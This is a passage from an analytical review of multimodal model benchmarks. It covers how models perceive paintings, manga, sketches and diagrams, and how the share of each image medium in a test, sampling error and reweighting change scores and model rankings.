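| GPT-5.5 | 80.0% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.9% | 96.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.1% | 62.7% |
| Pixtral Large | 29.1% | 28.6% |

The averages range from 29.1% to 82.8%, but they don't measure how well models see art. Claude Opus 4.6 got 94.6% on multiple choice but 23.9% on filling in blanks without a word list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 94.3% on multiple choice but 6.2% on finding wrong words. Spinaci and colleagues conclude that having art-historical knowledge and being able to use it are separate abilities.

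Of the 871 questions, 436 come with a picture, so comparing them with the rest gives a rough check on perception. Eleven of the 12 models did better on the questions with pictures, by between 6.0 and 18.5 percentage points. But the two groups of questions also differed in format and language. After Spinaci and colleagues adjusted for these differences and for which model was answering, a picture multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.765. At that ratio, a question that models would get right 80% of the time without a picture would be answered correctly about 75% of the time with one.

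Questions about pictures were somewhat harder, though the estimate compares different questions, not the same question with and without its picture. The pictures were also small, averaging about 470 by 463 pixels, so fine brushwork or a minor background figure may not have been visible. Question format had a much larger effect. The odds of a correct answer were less than a twentieth as high for finding wrong words as for multiple choice.

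Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *MMArt* that models describe what a painting shows quite well but are weak on its composition and historical context. They attribute this partly to datasets that describe each painting from only one point of view, and they built one that describes 74,234 paintings from four. To generate the historical descriptions, they gave a model documents about the artist and the movement, because a picture alone does not reveal this history. A model trained on many paintings could therefore still learn little art history if the captions described only what is visible, such as "woman with a pearl earring".

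Models can also score well without relying on the image. Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026), in *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, showed nine models a sketch and a shuffled list of its parts, and asked in what order a person had drawn them. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, scoring 0.89 out of 1 on a measure of how much of the human order it reproduced. The researchers then blanked the sketch, withheld it or substituted the wrong one, and concluded that the order came from the language side of the models, which drew on general knowledge of how people usually draw an object such as a cup.

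### Exact copies and wrong answers

Diagrams make it easier to separate seeing from reasoning, because a researcher can check whether a model has copied one correctly. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, Liu (2026) asked models to write down the structure of a computer-drawn diagram and then answer a counting question about it. The diagrams were grids of numbered dots joined by lines, patterns of black and white squares, or loops with or without arrowheads.

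The main model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on its "low" thinking setting, answered 63% of 392 questions correctly. It had copied the diagram exactly in 115 of its 144 wrong answers (80%). It also failed the other 29 questions when Liu replaced the picture with an exact written description, so misreading was not the only obstacle on those questions either.

The size of the correct answer affected accuracy far more than the kind of question did. One grid of 20 dots has 200 routes between two opposite corners that visit no dot twice, but 324,268 ways to connect all the dots without forming a loop. Each tenfold increase in the answer divided the odds of getting it right by 2.38. At that rate, a model that is right 80% of the time when the answer is around 100 would be right about 63% of the time when it is around 1,000.

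When the model could write a program and have it run, it answered 93% of the questions correctly from the pictures and 96% from exact descriptions. Training it on more diagrams would have done little to fix most of its original mistakes, since it had already read those diagrams correctly. Weaker models misread the diagrams more often. With its thinking mode off, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B miscopied the diagram in more than 40% of the questions about grids and loops.

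These diagrams are much cleaner than most artwork. Each line is either present or absent, so a diagram has a single correct transcription, unlike a painting. The study is therefore better evidence about charts and schematics than about watercolours, but it shows that a wrong answer about a drawing doesn't prove the model failed to perceive it.

### Comics and manga in late 2026

The clearest recent progress is in comics. *Manga Page Parser* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested five general models on 870 double-page spreads from 87 manga volumes. One task was to group drawings of the same character, who may appear in close-up, from behind or in a comically simplified form.

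A group counts only if it is both pure and complete. If P is the model's group and G is the full set of drawings of the character it matches best, then

purity = |P ∩ G| / |P| and completeness = |P ∩ G| / |G|

where |P ∩ G| is the number of drawings in both. Both figures must be at least 80%. Suppose a character appears ten times, and the model's group contains eight of those drawings and one of someone else. Purity is 89% and completeness is 80%, so the eight correct drawings count towards the score.

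The models did this task either in a single response or through a procedure that let them zoom in on parts of the page, keep notes on the story and revise earlier decisions. In a separate test, they answered 225 questions about the stories.

| Model | Grouping, single response | Grouping, with zoom and notes | Story questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 39.0% | 39.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.9% | 21.2% | 90.2% |
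| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36.3% | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 65.5% | 72.4% | 89.8% |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 83.8% | 87.0% | 96.0% |

MAGI v3, a model built for manga, scored 47.5% on grouping. GPT 6.1 Sol easily beat it in a single response, though Gemini 3.5 Flash, an older general model, scored far below MAGI v3.

There is no matching test on photographs, so these scores do not show whether models do worse on drawings than on photographs. Photographs of the same events could raise the 96% score on the story questions by at most four points. But those questions are a weak test of vision, because the models also received an exact transcript of the dialogue. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 90.2% of the questions correctly even though it was very poor at telling which drawings showed the same person.

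The grouping scores are better evidence about perception, but they also show how hard it is to trace a low score to training data. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 36.3% to 71.3% by examining the page more carefully, with no further training. The first score alone might have suggested that it had been trained on too little manga.

*Studying Comics at Scale with Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrara, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to study who speaks on 1,055 pages, each from a different American comic book. It first tested the model on manga characters whose gender human annotators had recorded. Without seeing the characters' names, the model gave the recorded gender for 95.5% of the characters it classified as a woman or a man. The figure was 92.7% for speech balloons, where the model also had to work out who was speaking.

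Those figures leave out the cases that the model marked as unclear or did not assign to one gender. Counting those cases as errors lowers the scores to about 90% for characters and 88% for balloons. Gender is also easier to get right than the speaker's identity, because a model that attributes a line to the wrong man still gets the gender right. Ferrara cites an earlier finding that general multimodal models performed close to chance at choosing the panel that completes a comic strip. That task requires more understanding of the story than identifying a speaker's gender, so the new results do not show that models can now do it.

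### Where errors persist

Multimodal models still have trouble with abrupt changes of style within a story. In one example from Li, Mao and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash treated a single character as several people because the artist had drawn the character in very different ways. It also attributed a short reply to the wrong speaker when the speech balloon did not clearly point to anyone. People also rely on drawing style and speech balloons to identify characters and speakers, so some of these cases may be hard for human readers too.

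Sparse sketches are another weak point, at least for older open models whose internals researchers can examine. In a pilot study, Utintu and colleagues took photographs with labelled parts, such as an animal's head or legs, and made a greyscale copy and three increasingly simple sketches of each. They measured where a model's attention fell when it was asked to find a part. As the sketches became simpler, accuracy fell substantially but attention stayed almost as concentrated, often in the wrong place.

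This is also a matched test because the content stays the same. The greyscale copy separates the effect of losing colour from the effect of losing texture and background. However, the test measures attention rather than answers, and a model might still answer correctly when its attention is slightly off.

In *O3SLM*, Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) attribute models' poor performance on hand-drawn sketches mainly to the lack of a large dataset that combines sketches, photographs and written instructions. They built such a dataset and trained a model on it. Their explanation fits the CLIP experiments, in which adding renditions to the training data more than doubled accuracy on renditions. To confirm it for larger models, researchers would need to train two models that differ only in whether their training data included the sketches.

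Some evidence suggests that the training method also matters. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tested models on familiar geometry diagrams and altered versions. Models trained to imitate worked examples with images did much worse on the altered diagrams. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, made answers more consistent across versions. Two models with similar scores on public benchmarks can therefore differ in how well they perform on unfamiliar drawings.

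Even recent models have trouble reading large diagrams. Liu tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on grids of 49 to 100 dots. The model solved 57 of 60 problems when it wrote programs from an exact description, but only 6 of 60 when it wrote them directly from the picture. When it read 96 new grids once each, it missed 2.8% of the horizontal lines and 0.8% of the vertical ones.

Small error rates like these can make a model misread a diagram. If a drawing has 150 lines and a model misses each with a probability of 1.8%, its chance of copying the whole drawing correctly is 0.982^150, or about 7%. One missing line can change the answer to a counting problem, whereas one missed detail would hardly affect a description of a photograph.

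Reading the same picture twice did not help much, because the model mostly missed the same lines both times. Liu then had it read a rotated copy and look closely at each place where the two readings disagreed. It copied 86 of the 96 grids exactly this way, compared with 57 after two upright readings. The method also worked on 48 large diagrams drawn to look like circuit boards, floor plans, transit maps and papers on a desk. The model copied 13 of them exactly after a single reading, and 35 to 37 when it also read a rotated copy, depending on the angle.

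## How the mix of test images changes scores and rankings

Most benchmarks combine the results for all their images into one score. That score depends on how well a model handles each medium and on how many images of each medium the test contains. Changing the mix can therefore move a model up or down a ranking even if the model stays the same.

### The score as a weighted average

Suppose w_m is the share of test images in medium m, and a_m is a model's accuracy on those images. The model's overall accuracy is then

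score = Σ w_m × a_m

where the sum covers every medium in the test and the shares add up to 1. A medium with no share has no effect on the score, however badly the model handles it, and a medium with a small share has little effect.

Two of the CLIP models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained make a convenient example. Model A learned only from natural images, while model B learned from an equally large set that included 16 million renditions. On the cleaned tests, A scored 39.72% on natural images and 17.81% on renditions, and B scored 38.58% and 42.07%. The formula gives these overall scores for tests with different shares of renditions:

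| Renditions in the test | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.7% | 38.6% | A |
| 1% | 39.5% | 38.6% | A |
| 4.5% | 38.7% | 38.7% | Tie |
| 10% | 37.5% | 38.9% | B |
| 25% | 34.2% | 39.5% | B |
| 50% | 28.8% | 40.3% | B |

A leads on photographs alone, but B leads once renditions exceed about 4.5% of the test. The crossover point is

crossover share = A's lead on natural images / (A's lead on natural images + B's lead on renditions) = 1.14 / (1.14 + 24.26) = 0.045

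B overtakes A at a low share of renditions because B's lead on renditions is about 21 times A's lead on natural images. With 1% renditions, A still comes first, and readers can't tell from the two overall scores that B leads by 24 points on renditions.

Changing the mix of test images can reverse the ranking of two models only if each leads on at least one medium. The model trained on a random sample of LAION did worse than B on both natural images and renditions, so no mix of these images would put it ahead of B. It would overtake A once renditions made up about 11% of the test images.

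The example is only illustrative, because the accuracies are averages over test sets that differ in categories and difficulty. On the original, uncleaned sets, B was ahead on both averages, though by only 0.04 points on natural images, so changing the mix would not reverse the ranking. This may be partly because the original "natural" sets already contain some renditions, which favour B.

Weighting subject domains differently can also change the order of models on a published leaderboard. *WorldBench* (Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 multimodal models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions in seven visual domains, including living things, scenes, the digital world and documents. In the published results, Qwen3.5-VL-Plus-Thinking averaged 59.3% and GPT-5.4-Thinking, on its high setting, averaged 58.2%. If each domain counts equally, GPT-5.4 leads by 59.9% to 59.5%. The published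 averages presumably give more weight to domains with more questions. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, but a leaderboard would still rank one model above the other.

Large changes in rank are less likely when models differ widely in ability. Yin and colleagues found that scores on WorldBench had an average correlation of 0.94 with scores on three other benchmarks, the lowest average of the four. They take this as a sign that a visually varied benchmark measures something different, but 0.94 is still very high. The open models in that comparison scored from about 35% to 57% on WorldBench, and models that far apart will usually keep their order when the images change. The mix of images matters more for models with similar scores, which are often the ones a buyer is choosing between.

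### Sampling error for a rare medium

Suppose the makers of a mostly photographic test decide to publish a separate score for renditions. They may not have enough of them. If a model has accuracy p on n independently chosen images, the 95% interval around its score extends in each direction by about

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

One percent of a 5,000-image test is 50 images. If a model gets half of them right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so its true accuracy on that kind of image could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%.

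| Images | Margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 points |
| 100 | 9.8 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 5,000 | 1.4 points |

The overall score for the same test has a margin of error of only 1.4 points. A reader could easily assume the rendition score is equally precise, especially if the report gives both to one decimal place.

The gap between two models' scores includes the error in both. If models A and B took a test with 50 renditions, their 24-point gap would have an interval of roughly 7 to 42 points, assuming independent errors. The test would probably detect that gap but could easily miss a 10-point gap. Giving both models the same images usually reduces the error in the gap, because an unusually hard set of drawings lowers both scores.

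Quadrupling the number of images halves the margin of error. To measure accuracy on renditions to within three percentage points, a test needs about 1,070 of them. If only 1% of its images were renditions, the test would need 107,000 images to include that many, so it is far easier to collect a thousand renditions deliberately.

These margins are also too narrow, because they are calculated as if every image were independent evidence. Fifty pages from one comic share an artist, a cast and a way of drawing hands, so they provide less evidence about comics in general than fifty pages from different comics would.

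### What people submit to multimodal models

One way to choose the mix is to copy what people submit. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) released 230,000 conversations about images, collected between February and September 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a free website for trying and comparing models. In 200,000 of them, the user talked to a single model. The other 30,000 were battles, in which two anonymous models answered the same prompt and the user voted for the better answer.

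Chou and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort the prompts into eight overlapping categories: describing an image, reading text, coding, identifying things, homework, humour, diagrams and creative writing. Most prompts required the model to read text. Direct chats had more coding, homework and diagrams, while battles had more descriptions, humour and creative writing. They suspect that people used direct chat to get free help from commercial models with everyday work. If so, the votes that determine the leaderboard come disproportionately from people playing with the models or testing them.

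The categories mostly describe tasks, so they give little information about medium. A request to explain a joke could come with a cartoon or a photograph. Counting every picture by medium would partly measure the website's choice of sources, because about 15% of the single-model conversations used pictures from its "random image" button. The button's five sources include *New Yorker* cartoons and WikiArt paintings. Chou and colleagues left these supplied pictures out of the battles and the category comparison. They also removed images with human faces before releasing the data, which probably lowered the share of photographs.

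The battle votes show how rankings change with the kind of request. These are the positions of seven of the 17 models:

| Model | All battles | Describing images | Reading text | Diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro Exp | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| InternVL2 26B | 9 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Reka Flash Preview | 11 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12 | 15 | 11 | 11 |
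| CogVLM2 19B | 16 | 12 | 16 | 16 |

An experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first overall but second to GPT-4o on diagrams, coding, reading text and identifying things. A leaderboard with the direct chats' mix of requests might have put GPT-4o first, but this is uncertain because Gemini was ahead on homework, which is also more common in direct chats.

These models are long out of date, and the votes measure preference, which depends only partly on accuracy. Voters tended to prefer longer answers, especially for descriptions, humour and creative writing. InternVL2's high position for descriptions fell when Chou and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, so its seventh place reflects its writing style more than its vision. Voters also rejected both answers in 31% of homework battles but only 11% of description battles, so a test full of description requests would make the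 same models look more capable.

Chou and colleagues also built a short test of 500 English prompts, sampled equally from clusters of similar topics, with GPT-4o as the judge. Its ranking of 16 models correlated at 0.97 with the live leaderboard, which suggests that rankings can stay similar even when the mix changes considerably. WildVision-Bench, a test built from another website's conversations, correlated at 0.80 with the same leaderboard, so the choice of prompts still matters.

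### Newer usage data

In *From Images to Tasks*, Ye, Counts and colleagues (October 2026) studied 42,617 conversations from August and September 2024 in which people uploaded images to Microsoft Copilot. They compared these with 23,413 ChatGPT conversations from November 2024 and January 2025.

To protect privacy, the paper's analysis used short summaries written by a language model instead of the images. The model then assigned each conversation one or two of ten abilities. Identifying or describing things was the most common, and about 74% of the conversations needed more than one ability. The paper gives inconsistent counts for reading text, from 3,804 to 7,136, so its exact percentages are unreliable.

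People often uploaded screenshots of code, web pages and spreadsheets instead of typing out the content. Two annotators checked 200 conversations and judged, on average, that only 30% needed an image. A test meant to match this use would need many screenshots, which are neither everyday photographs nor art.

Each source covers a different group of users. Chou and colleagues think most Chatbot Arena users live in North America, Europe and East Asia and work in technical fields, and they acknowledge that the data has few examples of medical images, maps and visual assistance. The Copilot sample covers personal accounts soon after the product gained image features, and leaves out business and school accounts. The ChatGPT sample covers Americans on desktop computers, so it probably has fewer snapshots than a phone sample would. The VizWiz photographs were taken by blind people.

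None of these sources gives the share of photographs, paintings, drawings and renders. They are also about two years old, and people may now submit different pictures as models have improved. The biggest obstacle to matching a test to real use is therefore a shortage of data about that use. The companies that run the assistants could publish a count by medium without releasing any images.

### Reporting scores by medium

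The simplest remedy is to publish a separate score for each medium, along with the number of images used to calculate it. Readers can then weight the scores to suit their own use. For example, someone choosing between models A and B for a photo library would look at the natural score, while an illustrator would look at the rendition score.

At the speed of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' annotator, one person could label an existing test of 5,000 images in five to seven hours. More detailed labels, such as "oil painting" or "woodcut", would take longer and require some expertise. A larger problem is that many existing tests contain too few renditions, so even after labelling, their scores on renditions would be too imprecise to use.

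Even with enough images, scores may differ between two media for reasons other than the medium. *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models remember long conversations that contain images. It divides the images into three visual formats: natural photographs, documents with a lot of text, and digital or symbolic interfaces such as screenshots and clock faces. These categories are more informative than a single label such as "diverse images", but the formats are tied to particular types of question. For example, photographs supply most of the evidence for questions about changing preferences, while synthetic clocks and calendars appear in questions that compare lengths of time. A low score on clocks could therefore mean that the model misread the clock or that it reasoned badly about time.

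MEMLENS also has no category for art. One of its example questions depends on a picture of Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, which does not fit any of the three formats well. Ren, Wang and colleagues did not set a target for each format, so the mix resulted from the topics they chose and the images that web searches returned.

WorldBench reports a score for each domain, but these scores are better for comparing models than for comparing domains. The question writers revised each question until at least one leading model got it wrong. This makes every domain difficult, so similar scores on two domains do not show that a model handles both equally well in ordinary use. The screening may also put the models used for it at a disadvantage.

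### Reweighting to expected use

If a benchmark reports accuracy by medium, anyone can replace the test's shares with the shares they expect in use:

expected accuracy = Σ u_m × a_m

Here u_m is the expected share of medium m. If 2% of the images submitted to an app are renditions, model A has an expected accuracy of 39.3% and model B 38.6%. If 30% are renditions, model A's expected accuracy falls to 33.1% and model B's rises to 39.6%. The calculation takes a few seconds and needs no new images, but its reliability depends on the usage figures and the accuracy measured for each medium.

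Reweighting also magnifies the error from a rare medium. On the test with 4,950 photographs and 50 renditions, a model with 50% accuracy on both would have a margin of error of 1.4 points on its overall score. If a developer reweights the results so that the 50 renditions determine half the score, the margin rises to about 7 points.

Ye and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks with Copilot use shows how severe this can be. They collected 866 tasks from a catalogue of 253 benchmark papers, and calculated a ratio for each pair of abilities:

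supply-to-demand ratio = share of benchmark tasks / share of real conversations

A ratio of 1 means that a pair is as common in benchmarks as in use. The pair of recognising something and reasoning about it had a ratio of 3.12, with 218 tasks, while recognising something and writing code had a ratio of 0.09, with only three. To match real use, each of those three tasks would have to count about 35 times as much as each of the 218, so one badly written task among the three could have a large effect on the result.

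Reweighting cannot correct for a medium that is missing from the test altogether. If a test has no watercolours, there is no watercolour accuracy to put into the formula, and assuming that a model handles them as well as photographs would bring back the original problem.

### Balanced collection

The third remedy is to collect enough images of each medium from the start. Galatolo, Cimino and Cogotti (2022) did this early on for image generators in *TeTIm-Eval*. They gathered 250 images in each of ten sub-categories (three of painting, three of drawing and four of photography) and captioned 30 images in each. People then saw a caption with a real image and a generated one, and tried to pick the real one.

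Across 5,010 answers, people were right 68% of the time. Averaging the published figures within each medium gives about 74% for paintings, 69% for photographs and 62% for drawings, so the generators were most convincing at drawing. A test with only photographs would have produced almost the same overall figure without showing these differences between media.

Galatolo and colleagues report results by sub-category with all five generators combined, and by generator with all sub-categories combined, so a reader cannot tell which generator was best at drawing. Splitting the results both ways would have left about 100 answers for each combination, with a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points. Because the sub-categories had equal shares of the test, photographs made up 40% of it and the other two media 30% each.

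*AesCanvas* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has a larger pool of 21,294 photographs, 17,939 paintings and 15,067 virtual images, which include game scenes, animation-style pictures and AI-generated images. One of its tests, in which models write critiques or suggest improvements, has 6,000 samples balanced across the three groups. The balance prevents any group from dominating the scores. About 2,000 samples per group should be enough for separate results, but the main results give each model one set of scores for all three, so readers cannot see which kinds of image a model handles poorly. Most of the paintings are Western classical works, so the test is not culturally balanced.

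Balancing the images in a test does not improve its scoring rule. A version of Qwen3-VL tuned on AesCanvas critiques scored 12.23 on BLEU, which measures how closely a text's wording matches a reference, while GPT-5.2 scored 2.84. But two people who rated critiques for 100 images gave GPT-5.2 an average of 3.9 and the tuned model 2.5.

In the second AesCanvas test, models judge whether an image suits a particular purpose, such as a poster for a festival. Its 301 cases cover painting, sculpture, illustration and comics, animation and digital images, photography, and film. If the cases were split evenly, each of these six groups would have about 50, and the margin at 50% accuracy would again be 14 points. Claude Opus 5 got 91.7% of all the cases right, and at that accuracy the margin for 50 cases would be about 8 points.

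Such tests are small because they take a lot of work to make. For Hu and colleagues' test, four researchers developed and reviewed 1,060 candidate cases and rejected more than 70% of them, some because a model could answer without the relevant cultural knowledge. For most of WorldBench's 2,000 concepts, its makers searched through a few hundred candidate images for one good example, then wrote a question by hand and checked it in several rounds of review. Every extra medium adds to this work, and recent art may also require the artists' permission.

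Testing equal numbers of photographs and renditions makes the overall score slightly less precise if real use is uneven. Suppose a developer expects 10% of images to be renditions and can test 5,000 images. At 50% accuracy, a test with 500 renditions has a margin of error of 1.4 points overall and 4.4 points on renditions. A test with 2,500 of each, reweighted to the expected 10%, has a margin of 1.8 points overall and 2.0 points on renditions. For most purposes, the much more reliable rendition score is worth a 0.4-point wider margin overall.

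### The case for narrow tests

A benchmark of only everyday photographs is sound if its makers state its scope and people use its scores accordingly. Photographs then have a share of 1 in the formula, so the score is the model's accuracy on photographs. Adding 50 drawings would make the score a slightly worse measure of that accuracy and provide very little information about drawings.

A narrow test can also serve its users better than a balanced one. For example, a developer building a tool for blind people would learn more from VizWiz than from a test made up of one-third paintings. DOCCI states plainly where its pictures came from and what they lack, and it would be unreasonable to demand that every small team also hire illustrators.

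This defence is convincing for a single test, but it may not hold once the score is combined with others. A leaderboard that averages ten photographic benchmarks under the heading "vision" omits any limits on scope that the individual benchmarks stated. The average has a smaller sampling error than any one of the scores, so it looks more authoritative, but it still doesn't measure performance on drawings.

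A collection of sound but narrow tests can also leave large gaps. In Ye and colleagues' data, writing code from images, combined with either recognition or reasoning, accounts for about 6% of Copilot conversations but only five of the 866 benchmark tasks. Even if each benchmark's scope is described accurately, developers have almost no way to measure that use. A similar count by medium would show whether paintings, drawings and renders are also underrepresented.
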